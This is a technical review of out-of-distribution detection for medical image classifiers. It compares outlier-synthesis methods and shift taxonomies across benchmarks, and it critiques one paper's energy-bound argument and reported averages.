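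The latent is a block of numbers with channels, rows and columns. Outlier Aware Learning averages over the channels and rows, so a latent with 4 channels on a 64 by 64 grid shrinks to 64 numbers. It then uses a contrastive loss rather than an energy loss to push the classifier's features for real images away from these outliers. The energy score is still the detector at test time.

Gao and colleagues argue that outlier pictures complicate training, and that their method needs less computation and only a few outliers. But skipping the decoder removes only the last stage of generation, so most of the saving in computation must come from making fewer outliers. The averaging also discards most of what distinguishes one picture from another, and it isn't obvious how much of the original outlier remains.

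Outliers can also be features taken from real images. A typical convolutional classifier computes its feature vector from a feature map, a grid with one vector for each region of the image. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the classifier's last layer to each of these vectors separately. If a region's probability for the image's correct class is below a threshold (10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), the method treats the region as background and its vector as an outlier. Training then penalizes background vectors that are longer than a set limit, because shorter vectors tend to give smaller logits and so higher energy.

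This requires no generator or edited pictures, because the outliers are already inside the training images. Ye and colleagues chose background because many OOD photographs share branches, flowers or scenery with ID ones. But the selection relies on the classifier being right. If it mistakes a melanoma for a mole, the regions showing the melanoma may count as background, and training would then weaken the response to them.

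In object detection for driving, the stage at which outliers are introduced can be important. An object detector first proposes boxes and then classifies their contents. VOS adds outliers after the boxes are proposed, so they can train the detector to flag a box as an outlier but not to find an object it has missed. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the outliers into the scene itself. It uses ChatGPT to suggest objects that would be unusual on a street and Stable Diffusion to paint them over cars or onto empty road, then trains the detector to find them as an extra class.

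The two choices for the main methods are:

| Method | Where it chooses the outlier | What enters the network |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | Feature space | Feature vector |
| Jigsaw, random convolution | Pixel space | Image |
| GAN | The generator's output, judged by classifier and discriminator | Image |
| Dream-OOD, BOOD | Text-aligned feature space | Image |
| Outlier Aware Learning | A transformer's feature space | Averaged diffusion latent |
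| Local background features | Regions of a real image | Vectors from the feature map |
| Street-scene editing | A word and a place in the image | Edited image |

Comparing VOS with jigsaws changes both how the outliers are generated and where they enter the network. Comparing Dream-OOD's images with the same sampled vectors fed in directly would be a cleaner test of the entry point.

### Cost, and pictures that aren't outliers

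Du and colleagues reported training times for ImageNet-100. VOS took about 8.2 hours, the same as a classifier trained without outliers, while NPOS took 8.4 and the GAN method 13.4. Dream-OOD took 26.8 hours in total: 8.2 to align the features, 10.1 to generate the pictures and 8.5 to train the final classifier. BOOD takes about as long as Dream-OOD, since generating the pictures takes hours and choosing the features takes minutes. On CIFAR-100, the pictures for either method fill almost 12 gigabytes. Jigsaws and random convolutions need no second model, and a program can make new ones at every iteration.

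A diffusion model needs more resources than shuffling, but it can add content that the training set lacks. Shuffling a skin photograph, for example, never produces a bone. But a generator doesn't always produce the object named in the prompt. Ilyas and colleagues found that when they asked Stable Diffusion for a penguin, it sometimes painted a new car and sometimes painted nothing. They used a second model, Grounding DINO, to check the edited area for both "penguin" and "car". If it found a car, they restored the original image, and if it found nothing, they dropped the label. This left them with 11% fewer outliers than attempts. In their tests, the quality of these labels affected performance more than the number of outliers or the kinds of object.

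Checking the generated images is much harder in medicine. Many models can recognize a car, but a model that could reliably identify whether a generated lesion is a melanoma could already do much of what the classifier is meant to do. A dermatologist could review the images, but synthesis was supposed to avoid that labour.

The generator also has to produce realistic images in the domain. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may do worse on datasets that differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data, and close-up photographs of skin lesions are probably rare in a general web collection. If Stable Diffusion generates a lesion in the style of an ordinary photograph, the classifier can learn to reject the style without learning anything about unfamiliar diseases. A hospital could train a generator on its own images, but the training data would include only the diseases in its collection.

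*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses patches from around the edge of a lesion as outliers, so it needs no generator. One of the paper's conference reviewers welcomed this but doubted that it would work when the edge is blurred, noisy or irregular. Most of the test images were skin photographs with a clearly outlined lesion in the middle.

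## Is a change of imaging modality a near or a far shift?

Some researchers treat a CT scan shown to an X-ray or MRI classifier as a covariate shift, some as near-OOD and others as a completely unrelated input. The label matters because people usually expect near-OOD data to be hard to detect and far-OOD data to be easy. A good result on "far" data is hard to interpret without knowing which images the researchers put in that group.

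### One image, several labels

Narayanaswamy and colleagues divide OOD data into two groups, novel classes and modality shifts. Novel classes are unseen conditions in the same kind of image. Modality shifts are images from "disparate image modalities or organs", which they describe as semantically unrelated to the training data. For their skin-lesion classifier, knee X-rays, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina are all modality shifts. Modality shift is clearly the more distant group, though the paper doesn't use the words "near" and "far".

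The label for a shift depends on the classifier as well as the image. Camelyon-17 is a collection of microscope images of breast tissue from five medical centres. In their experiments, it counts as a modality shift for the skin-lesion classifier, a semantic shift for a classifier of bowel tissue, and a covariate shift for a classifier trained on images from four of the centres and tested on the fifth. Calling it a semantic shift for the bowel-tissue classifier is odd, because going from bowel to breast is a change of organ and so a modality shift by their own definition.

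Gutbrod and colleagues categorize these shifts differently in OpenMIBOOD. One of their classifiers uses T1-weighted MRI scans of the brain to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. T1 and T2 weighting are two ways of running an MRI scanner that give tissues different brightness. For example, fluid is dark in T1 and bright in T2. For this classifier, Gutbrod and colleagues treat T2 scans as covariate-shifted ID data, CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD, and MRI scans of the heart or abdomen as far-OOD. Under the definition in *Know Your Space*, the CT, heart and abdominal scans would all be modality shifts.

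Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, had proposed a third category for such cases. They consider a chest X-ray classifier that receives either a chest CT or a low-contrast chest X-ray, both from a patient with a condition it knows. Neither image shows a new class, so the standard scheme calls both covariate shifts. But the classifier may still label the low-contrast X-ray correctly, whereas its answer on the CT would be meaningless. Hong and colleagues therefore define three kinds of shift:

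- Contextual shift is a change of modality or body part.
- Semantic shift is a new class, such as an unseen disease.
- Covariate shift is a change in viewing angle, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group.

They want a detector to reject contextual shifts "without any hesitation", whereas a good classifier should learn to handle covariate shifts. T1 and T2 scans both come from MRI, so switching between them probably counts as a change of protocol in this scheme, which would agree with OpenMIBOOD's label.

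Gutbrod and colleagues accept the CT example but not the new category. They keep the older scheme and classify a contextual difference as near-OOD if it is large enough to "reasonably anticipate unreliable classification performance". They object that the new category doesn't account for some semantic shifts, such as those between human and animal tissue. This objection is weak, since Hong and colleagues could add species to their list of patient-group differences. A better objection is that "contextual shift" covers both a CT of the same brain and an MRI of the abdomen, which may not be equally hard to detect. Hong and colleagues' categories are more useful for deciding what to do with an image than for predicting whether a detector will flag it.

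Other researchers classify a change of modality differently. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues classify a CT shown to an X-ray model as a covariate shift and reserve far-OOD for everyday photographs. They cite Hong and colleagues, who had used the same CT example to argue against calling it a covariate shift. *MARVEL* (2026) also uses everyday photographs as far-OOD, and it treats optical coherence tomography, which images the retina in cross-section, as near-OOD for a classifier of ordinary retinal photographs.

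Even a change of stain can be labelled near in one paper and far in another. Pathologists usually stain tissue with hematoxylin and eosin, but they also use antibodies that mark particular proteins. *MARVEL* classes a switch to antibody staining as the milder of its two near-OOD shifts. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) puts antibody-stained slides in a "very-far" group, beyond tumours from other organs. Its best AUROC was 99.96% on the antibody-stained slides and between 93.65% and 99.08% on the other organs, so the group it labels farther was at least easier to detect.

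*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts out-of-distribution inputs by cause rather than as near or far. An input may be unrelated to the task, incorrectly prepared, or missing from the training data because of how that data was selected, as with an unseen disease. For a chest X-ray classifier, MRI scans and wrist X-rays both count as unrelated to the task.

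| Source | New modality | New organ, same modality |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanaswamy and colleagues | Modality shift | Modality shift by definition, but semantic shift for breast tissue |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | Near-OOD for CT, covariate shift for T2 | Far-OOD |
| Hong and colleagues | Contextual shift | Contextual shift |
| Ju and colleagues | Covariate shift | Covariate shift for colon tissue shown to a lung model |
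| Cao and colleagues | Unrelated input | Unrelated input |

### Three kinds of distance

Researchers disagree partly because they use "far" to mean three things: difference in meaning, difference in image statistics, and distance in the classifier's features.

Difference in meaning depends on what the image shows and whether any of the classifier's labels could be correct for it. For example, a T2 scan of an Alzheimer's patient has a correct label, but an MRI of a heart does not. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2022) separates difference in meaning from visual similarity. It uses "near-OOD" for images that look like the training data but differ in meaning, and "shifted" for images that look different but have much the same meaning.

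Image statistics are properties that a program can compute from the pixels without a neural network, such as how many are dark or bright. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) builds a detector from these alone. It counts how many points of a scan fall into each brightness range, treats the counts as a feature vector, and measures how far that vector is from those of the training scans, for example by Mahalanobis distance. This method took second place in one track of the 2022 Medical Out-of-Distribution challenge. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) describes a version that first compresses the counts with principal component analysis. The method ignores where the bright and dark points are, so a scan cut into pieces and rearranged would have the same counts as the original.

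Distance in the classifier's features depends on what the classifier has learned. In Gutbrod and colleagues' surgical videos, for instance, medium smoke is hard to detect. They suggest that the network mostly encodes the instruments it has to identify, so smoke elsewhere in the frame hardly affects its features. They expect smoke to have more effect on a network that classifies organs.

None of these distances directly measures whether the classifier still gives correct answers. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. They flagged any image that was further from its nearest training image in feature space than about 99% of reference images were. In four networks, this rule flagged 48% to 92% of the same simulated images without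 the noise, although the networks still classified them with high accuracy. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, which the networks classified less accurately. A hospital that rejected images by feature distance could therefore discard many that its classifier would have labelled correctly.

This makes it hard to say which covariate shifts a detector should catch. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes these shifts as a continuum, from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. The right cutoff depends on the classifier and on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

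### What OpenMIBOOD tested

Gutbrod and colleagues built three benchmarks, each around one ID dataset, with 14 datasets in all, and ran 24 post-hoc methods on them. OASIS-3 is the brain-scan benchmark described above. MIDOG contains small crops of stained tumour tissue, which the classifier sorts into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. PhaKIR contains frames from gallbladder operations, and the classifier identifies which of six instruments is visible, if any.

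In MIDOG, the covariate shift is a different slide scanner. The near-OOD images show other cancers, some from dogs, and the far-OOD images show cervical cells and breast cells prepared in other ways. In PhaKIR, the covariate shift is smoke, the near-OOD frames show other instruments and operations, and the far-OOD images show bowel polyps and eye surgery.

The table gives average AUROC in percent for energy and four of the strongest methods. MDS is the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class. Residual measures how far the features extend in directions where the training features hardly vary. GCOS places its outliers in the same kind of direction. ViM turns the Residual score into an extra logit and combines it with energy. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from all the intermediate layers.

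| Benchmark and shift | Energy | MDS | Residual | ViM | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, covariate | 54.46 | 58.60 | 60.26 | 59.73 | 99.19 |
| MIDOG, near | 56.85 | 63.21 | 65.78 | 62.67 | 91.84 |
| MIDOG, far | 84.45 | 90.91 | 92.35 | 84.78 | 100.00 |
| PhaKIR, covariate | 31.99 | 56.04 | 57.12 | 72.39 | 65.05 |
| PhaKIR, near | 40.18 | 76.48 | 76.99 | 81.14 | 97.11 |
| PhaKIR, far | 34.34 | 51.47 | 57.31 | 55.34 | 98.50 |
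| OASIS-3, covariate | 33.86 | 96.31 | 96.97 | 98.82 | 100.00 |
| OASIS-3, near | 49.39 | 96.15 | 96.70 | 98.40 | 99.46 |
| OASIS-3, far | 69.65 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Energy does worse than every other method in all nine rows, and in five of them it is below 50%, which is worse than chance. Tuning doesn't explain this, because Gutbrod and colleagues chose each method's settings using near-OOD validation images, which a hospital might not have.

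The ranking is very different on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, where Gutbrod and colleagues report far-OOD AUROCs of 89.61% for energy and 74.25% for MDS. They leave the exact reason open, but suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make the features of familiar images more compact and distances from them more informative.

MDSEns's almost perfect results need to be read with caution, as *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also warns. Its early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, so it may mainly detect differences in image statistics. MIDOG provides a good test of this. Five of its seven near-OOD groups combine a different cancer with a visible difference in scanner or staining, and on these MDSEns had AUROCs of at least 98.95%. The other two groups differ from the training data in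 the type of cancer but not noticeably in how the images were made, and on these its AUROCs were only 71.50% and 73.78%. Those two figures are the most relevant to a hospital that wants to detect an unseen disease on its own scanner.

### When the distances disagree

The brain-scan results show how much the kind of distance matters. This table compares energy with KNN, which scores an image by the distance from its features to the k-th nearest training image's features. Figures are AUROC in percent, from Gutbrod and colleagues:

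| Test images | Benchmark's label | What changed | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 brain MRI | Covariate shift | Tissue contrast | 19.80 | 100.00 |
| T1 brain MRI, different scanner | Covariate shift | Scanner | 47.92 | 97.56 |
| T1 brain MRI, stroke | Near-OOD | Disease, data source | 55.77 | 96.25 |
| T1 brain MRI, large tumours | Near-OOD | Disease, data source | 51.37 | 96.71 |
| Brain CT | Near-OOD | Imaging method | 41.02 | 100.00 |
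| Heart MRI | Far-OOD | Organ | 63.70 | 100.00 |
| Abdominal MRI | Far-OOD | Organ | 75.60 | 100.00 |

In meaning, the T2 scans and the scans from a different scanner are the closest to the training data. The T2 scans show the same patients and have the same correct labels. But their image statistics are clearly different, and KNN separated them perfectly from T1 scans, which it did not do for strokes or tumours. So this supposedly mild shift was easier to detect in feature space than two of the benchmark's near-OOD shifts.

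Energy gave almost the opposite result. It ranked the T2 scan as more familiar than the T1 scan in about 80 of 100 pairings. It also scored below 50% on CT. Energy did best on the heart and abdomen, where both the organ and the meaning had changed, though 63.70% on hearts is still poor.

Energy and KNN use the same feature vector, so the information that separates T2 from T1 must be in the features. Energy doesn't capture it because the energy score depends only on the logits. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing energy, had an AUROC of 99.96% on the T2 scans, but only 63.25% on strokes.

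The 100% AUROC figures can't show whether a heart scan is further away than a T2 scan, because AUROC depends only on ranking and both are already beyond all the familiar images. The heart and abdominal collections are also small, with 30 and 20 scans before Gutbrod and colleagues set some aside for validation.

CT is the hardest case to call near or far. The patients and their diagnoses are the same, which suggests a covariate shift. But the classifier relies partly on shrinkage of brain tissue, which is less visible on CT, so the image may not contain enough evidence to find the correct label. Calling CT "near" is misleading unless the word refers to the brain and the diagnosis rather than to appearance or features.

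A knee X-ray has no correct label in either a chest X-ray classifier or a skin-lesion classifier, so knees differ from both training sets about equally in meaning. Their image statistics are much closer to those of chest X-rays, which are also grey images of bone and soft tissue, than to those of skin-lesion images. Even so, the skin-lesion classifier with VOS had an AUROC of only 23.02% on knees. We can't tell from this AUROC where the knees lay in feature space, because an image can be far from the training data there and still have low energy, as the T2 scans show.

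### Is a far shift easier to detect?

On everyday photographs, far shifts are usually easier to detect than near ones. In the ImageNet results that Gutbrod and colleagues report, energy had an average AUROC of 76.35% on near-OOD data and 89.61% on far-OOD data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) graded test images by the size of their semantic and covariate shifts and found that most methods improved significantly as the semantic shift grew.

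They also found that some methods flag images with a large covariate shift, even though the standard scheme treats such images as familiar. In the ImageNet results, for example, Energy had an AUROC of 86.82% on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes, well above its near-OOD average. So an unusual picture of a known object can be easier to flag than an ordinary photograph of an unknown one.

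On the medical datasets MIDOG and OASIS-3, energy detects far-OOD data better than near-OOD data, as expected, but on PhaKIR it does worse. MDS and Residual also do worse on PhaKIR's far-OOD data, and ViM's AUROC falls from 81.14% on near-OOD data to 55.34% on far-OOD data. One reason is that the classifier often assigned the far-OOD polyp images to its "no instrument" class with higher scores than it gave familiar images. But only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so "no instrument" is nearly always correct. Although these images are very different from those of a gallbladder operation, they still fit one of the classifier's labels, so it isn't obvious that a high score on them is a mistake.

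Cao and colleagues found the usual order more clearly. They tested detectors on frontal and side-view chest X-rays, retinal photographs, and slides of lymph-node tissue. Many methods detected unrelated and badly prepared images adequately, except on the tissue slides. No method detected unseen diseases in chest X-rays significantly more accurately than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the network's features to separate familiar from foreign images had the best average accuracy across all tests.

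However, we can learn little about changes of modality from these results. Although Cao and colleagues give an MRI scan as an example of an unrelated input, most of their unrelated test images were digits, letters, everyday photographs or noise. They added X-rays of bones and joints for the chest classifiers and blood smears for the tissue classifier. They also trained each detector on some foreign datasets before testing it on others, which probably helped most with inputs this easy to recognize.

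*A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tests the same-modality case with a chest X-ray classifier and X-rays of other body parts. Without a separate detector, the classifier rejected none of these X-rays, while Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 98.2%. A method trained on real outliers reached 99.9%, although some of those outliers came from one of the three test collections. Hong and colleagues report a similar pattern across several studies, in which Mahalanobis distance tends to do well on a new modality or organ and badly on a new disease.

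The order is less predictable for models that compare images with text. Ju and colleagues tested medical vision-language models, which label an image by finding the best-matching description, such as "a fundus image showing diabetic retinopathy". Their version of energy uses the similarities between image and text in place of logits. These are its AUROCs in percent without further training:

| Model and familiar images | Unseen disease | Covariate shift | Everyday photographs |
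|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, retinal photographs | 39.8 | 43.8 (wide-field camera) | 71.4 |
| UniMed-CLIP, chest X-rays | 43.7 | 58.9 (CT) | 45.4 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | 49.9 | 43.5 (colon tissue) | 84.0 |

Photographs were the easiest to detect for the retinal and tissue models, but the chest model tended to rank them as slightly more familiar than chest X-rays. Ju and colleagues noticed that some medical models put nearly all everyday photographs into a single class with high confidence. An ordinary CLIP model could hardly classify the medical images but separated them from photographs almost perfectly. The researchers suggest this is because its training data contained few medical images.

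A change that improved detection of one kind of shift could also worsen detection of another. With a softmax-based score, more detailed text descriptions raised the chest model's AUROC on CT from 75.9% to 82.5% but lowered it on photographs from 62.9% to 35.1%.

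## What happened when the synthesis space was varied in medical imaging?

In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained medical classifiers with outliers made either in feature space or as images, then tested the classifiers on novel classes and modality shifts. Classifiers trained with image outliers were usually much better at detecting modality shifts. Those trained with feature-space outliers were better at detecting novel classes in most datasets, though often only slightly. Training with a combination of feature-space inliers and image outliers worked best in almost all cases.

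### Ten datasets and six methods

Eight of the ten datasets come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Five of these cover blood cells, bowel tissue, skin lesions, cross-sections of the retina, and kidney tissue. The other three contain abdominal CT scans, each from a different viewing direction. The remaining two datasets are ISIC2019, the skin-lesion collection from the running example, and NCT, which has 100,000 microscope images of bowel tissue in nine categories. The ten datasets provide less independent evidence than ten unrelated ones would, because three come from the same CT scans, and skin lesions and bowel tissue each appear at both low and high resolution.

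For the small images, the researchers trained a WideResNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. For ISIC2019 and NCT, they used 224-pixel images and trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, for 50 epochs.

They also withheld some classes from each dataset to serve as novel ones. For example, the bowel-tissue classifier never trained on mucus, normal mucosa or empty background. The MedMNIST classifiers each had one to three withheld classes. In the CT datasets, the withheld classes are organs rather than diseases, so they could also count as modality shifts under the paper's definition. Each dataset had only one split, and a different choice might have given different results.

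For modality shifts, each MedMNIST classifier received images from the other datasets. The two larger classifiers received chest X-rays, knee X-rays, retinal photographs and images from each other's datasets, and the skin classifier also received images of breast tissue.

The six methods differ in their inliers and outliers:

| Method | Inliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| G-ODIN | None | None |
| VOS | Training images | Tails of the class Gaussians in feature space |
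| VOS++ | AugMix images | Tails of the class Gaussians in feature space |
| NDA | Training images | Jigsaws and random convolutions |
| NDA++ | AugMix images | Jigsaws and random convolutions |
| Combined recipe | Tails of the class Gaussians in feature space | Jigsaws and random convolutions |

NDA stands for negative data augmentation, and G-ODIN is a version of ODIN that needs no outlier data. The other five methods use the energy score and squared hinge losses, with margins of −20 for inliers and −7 for outliers. The researchers chose these margins using ISIC2019 and kept them for every other dataset.

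Using one loss throughout makes the comparison fairer, but it also means "VOS" here isn't quite the published method, which uses a logistic loss and performed better with it than with the hinge loss. "NDA" also differs from the published method, because the version here doesn't train a GAN.

### One region, two labels

The combined recipe samples its inliers from the same class Gaussians that VOS uses for its outliers. It trains the classifier to assign low energy to points from the tails, rather than the high energy that VOS trains it to assign.

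Du and colleagues take the least likely of 10,000 draws per class as an outlier. Narayanaswamy and colleagues take the 64th least likely as an inlier. If the features are Gaussian, these points lie at the following Mahalanobis radii:

| Number of features | Typical draw | 64th least likely (inlier) | Least likely (outlier in VOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (WideResNet) | 11.3 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| 2,048 (ResNet-50) | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.9 |

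With 2,048 features, the two radii differ by only 2%, and in this study they may not differ at all. The paper describes only one sampling rule, so its VOS experiments may also have used the 64th draw. In that case, VOS and the recipe trained on the same kind of point with opposite targets.

Both labels have some merit, because features in the tail of a class could well come from either an unseen disease or an unusual melanoma. If the features are Gaussian, about 64 in 10,000 valid images lie further out than the recipe's inlier. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* warns that VOS outliers may overlap with normal data when the feature space doesn't separate normal from abnormal well. Training on overlapping outliers would raise the energy of valid images.

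Conversely, the recipe risks lowering the energy of unseen diseases whose features fall in the same tail. It relies on the image outliers to limit this.

### Does the energy bound explain the recipe?

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using tail points as inliers. They assume that the classifier behaves like linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance. For a feature vector h, the energy of class c is then

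E(h, c) = −μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − log β_c

where μ_c is the class mean, Σ the shared covariance and β_c the prior probability of the class. The logits are therefore linear in h, as in Morteza and Li's counterexample.

Their first inequality compares the energy at the mean of class k with the energy at a tail point t:

E(μ_k, k) − E(t, k) < ½ (t − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t + μ_k)

This is correct. Subtracting the left side from the right leaves ½ (t − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ_k), which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from t to the mean and is positive unless t equals the mean.

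Applying the inequality to every class j gives a lower bound on the energy score of t:

E(t) > −log Σ_j exp(−E(μ_j, j) + ½ (t − μ_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t + μ_j))

The paper uses k for both the class that t comes from and the classes in the sum, but this bound is also correct if the two are given separate letters. The researchers then argue that, because training lowers E(t), it tends to shrink t − μ_k and so pulls tail samples towards their class means. Narayanaswamy and colleagues make the same claim in the slides for their conference talk.

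The conclusion doesn't follow, because a lower bound only limits how far the energy can fall. For the bound to drop, the term containing t − μ_j would have to grow, which is the opposite of what the argument requires.

The class means also cancel out of the bound. Substituting the formula for E(μ_j, j) turns each exponent into log β_j + ½ tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t, and since the priors add up to 1, what remains is

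E(t) > −½ tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t

This depends on t's distance from the origin of feature space and contains no information about its distance from any class mean.

The inference can fail badly, as a one-dimensional example shows. Two equally common classes are centred at 2 and −2, each with a variance of 1. A tail point at 5 has an energy of −7.3, above its bound of −12.5, while the class mean at 2 has an energy of −1.3 and a bound of −2. Moving the tail point to the mean would therefore raise its energy by 6, so under the model that the argument assumes, minimizing energy would favour points further out.

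The loss can't directly move a sampled point. It changes the last layer's weights, and it could update the feature extractor only if the code passed gradients back through the stored features that define the Gaussians.

A simpler explanation is that the inlier term trains the last layer to give low energy to the whole class, including its edges, so the detector accepts unusual but valid images. This explanation is plausible without the bound, and the experiments can also be judged without it.

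### Results on the ten datasets

These are the average AUROCs in percent. The last row is the mean of the ten rows above it.

| Familiar data | Modality shift: VOS | NDA | Recipe | Novel classes: VOS | NDA | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 54.9 | 80.7 | 97.1 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| NCT (bowel tissue) | 85.3 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 86.4 | 67.5 | 94.2 |
| BloodMNIST | 89.4 | 96.2 | 99.7 | 44.7 | 66.0 | 89.1 |
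| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 77.5 | 96.1 | 98.9 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 71.2 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 64.1 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 67.5 | 51.2 | 75.5 |
| OCTMNIST (retina) | 50.1 | 92.8 | 99.6 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 78.9 |
| TissueMNIST (kidney) | 72.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 83.4 |
| OrganAMNIST (CT, axial) | 73.7 | 70.2 | 99.7 | 62.2 | 44.4 | 98.1 |
| OrganSMNIST (CT, sagittal) | 51.5 | 94.0 | 98.2 | 47.0 | 83.9 | 93.9 |
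| OrganCMNIST (CT, coronal) | 56.6 | 93.2 | 99.1 | 58.8 | 83.8 | 97.5 |
| Mean | 67.6 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 59.9 | 86.5 |

On modality shifts, NDA beat VOS in nine of the ten datasets, and its mean was 22 points higher. VOS was ahead only on the axial CT scans, by 3.5 points.

VOS beat NDA on novel classes in seven datasets, but NDA had a slightly higher mean because it won three others by 21 to 37 points. VOS led by only 0.6 points on ISIC2019 and 2.0 on PathMNIST. On PathMNIST and TissueMNIST, both methods tended to rank novel classes as more familiar than known ones, so VOS's lead there has little practical value. The evidence for using image outliers to detect modality shifts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using feature-space outliers to detect novel classes.

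VOS loses even that limited advantage with AugMix inliers. NDA++ beat VOS++ in seven of the ten datasets on both kinds of shift. On modality shifts, NDA++ averaged 82.3% and VOS++ averaged 72.8%, a gap less than half as large as with ordinary training images as inliers.

The first version of the study was *Revisiting Inlier and Outlier Specification for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022). Its discussion recommends VOS and VOS++ for semantic shifts, crediting them with significant gains over both NDA and G-ODIN. The results don't support the claimed gain over G-ODIN, which beat VOS on novel classes in seven of the ten datasets, with a mean of 64.8%. The 2023 paper drops the recommendation and credits the inliers of the combined recipe instead.

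G-ODIN may also have detected modality shifts better than the summary table indicates. The table gives its AUROC for the retinal classifier as 49.0%, but the detailed results range from 78.0% to 99.1% and average 95.0%. Several of G-ODIN's other MedMNIST averages don't match the detailed results either, although those for VOS and NDA do. Recalculating G-ODIN's averages raises its mean over the ten datasets from 81.5% to 87.7%, only two points below NDA's. A detector trained without synthetic outliers could therefore detect many of these modality shifts, though its AUROC on ISIC2019 was only 70.9%.

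The combined recipe had the highest average on modality shifts in all ten datasets and on novel classes in nine. The exception was PathMNIST, where VOS++ scored 71.7% on novel classes, half a point more than the combined recipe. The 2023 paper says the recipe was best on every dataset, but the 2022 version mentions the exception.

The 15% to 35% gain reported in the abstract is the recipe's improvement over typical baselines, not over the best one for each dataset. Against the best competitor in each row, the mean gain was less than 6 points on modality shifts and about 10 on novel classes. Narayanaswamy and colleagues' poster gives a range of 15% to 25%.

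### Large differences between individual test collections

The results for the skin-lesion classifier show how much an average can hide (AUROC in percent):

| Test images | VOS | VOS++ | NDA | NDA++ | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld lesion types | 75.04 | 68.69 | 65.41 | 68.38 | 74.00 |
| Healthy skin | 61.33 | 78.80 | 67.06 | 72.01 | 81.55 |
| Cropped skin patches | 80.53 | 79.27 | 82.73 | 85.50 | 93.90 |
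| Breast tissue | 66.71 | 57.15 | 83.69 | 85.29 | 99.77 |
| Bowel tissue | 32.02 | 81.27 | 71.33 | 78.84 | 98.58 |
| Knee X-rays | 23.02 | 83.47 | 89.25 | 94.73 | 94.08 |
| Chest X-rays | 76.80 | 80.93 | 83.18 | 62.08 | 96.94 |
| Retinal photographs | 76.33 | 87.39 | 76.04 | 76.65 | 95.86 |

The novel-class average covers the first three rows, and the modality-shift average covers the other five. VOS's modality-shift average of 54.9% is low mainly because of its scores on the knee and bowel tissue collections. On the other three collections it averaged 73.3%, compared with 81.0% for NDA, though it scored slightly higher than NDA on retinal photographs.

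Changing only the inliers reversed the result on knees. VOS++ makes its outliers in feature space, as VOS does, but its AUROC on knees was 83.47%, 60 points higher than VOS's. Training with feature-space outliers therefore doesn't always make a detector miss knee X-rays.

VOS's failure on knees was also specific to the skin classifier. For the classifier trained on bowel tissue, VOS had an AUROC of 95.26% on the same kind of X-ray. With this classifier, AugMix inliers lowered the AUROC on knees to 58.87% for VOS++ and from 96.63% to 44.67% for NDA++. NDA++, which was trained on image outliers, therefore ranked knee X-rays as slightly more familiar than bowel tissue.

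NDA also failed severely in some cases. When the kidney-tissue classifier received cross-sections of the retina, NDA's AUROC was 13.7%, compared with 46.8% for VOS and 77.6% for the combined recipe. When the axial CT classifier received blood cells, NDA's AUROC was 32.4% and VOS's was 64.7%. So training on image outliers reduces the risk of missing plainly foreign images but doesn't remove it.

For someone mainly worried about unseen diseases, the table's first row, which covers the withheld lesions, matters more than the novel-class average. VOS beat NDA by almost ten points on those lesions, but by only 0.6 in the average, which adds healthy skin and cropped patches. The recipe's large lead in the average also comes from those two collections, since it was a point behind VOS on the withheld lesions.

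The recipe does slightly better than VOS on those lesions when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, with 67.71% against 65.30%, according to the supplement to a later workshop paper, *Exploring Inlier and Outlier Specification for Improved Medical OOD Detection* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2023). Since each method leads on one measure by a small margin, it's best to treat them as equal on unseen lesions.

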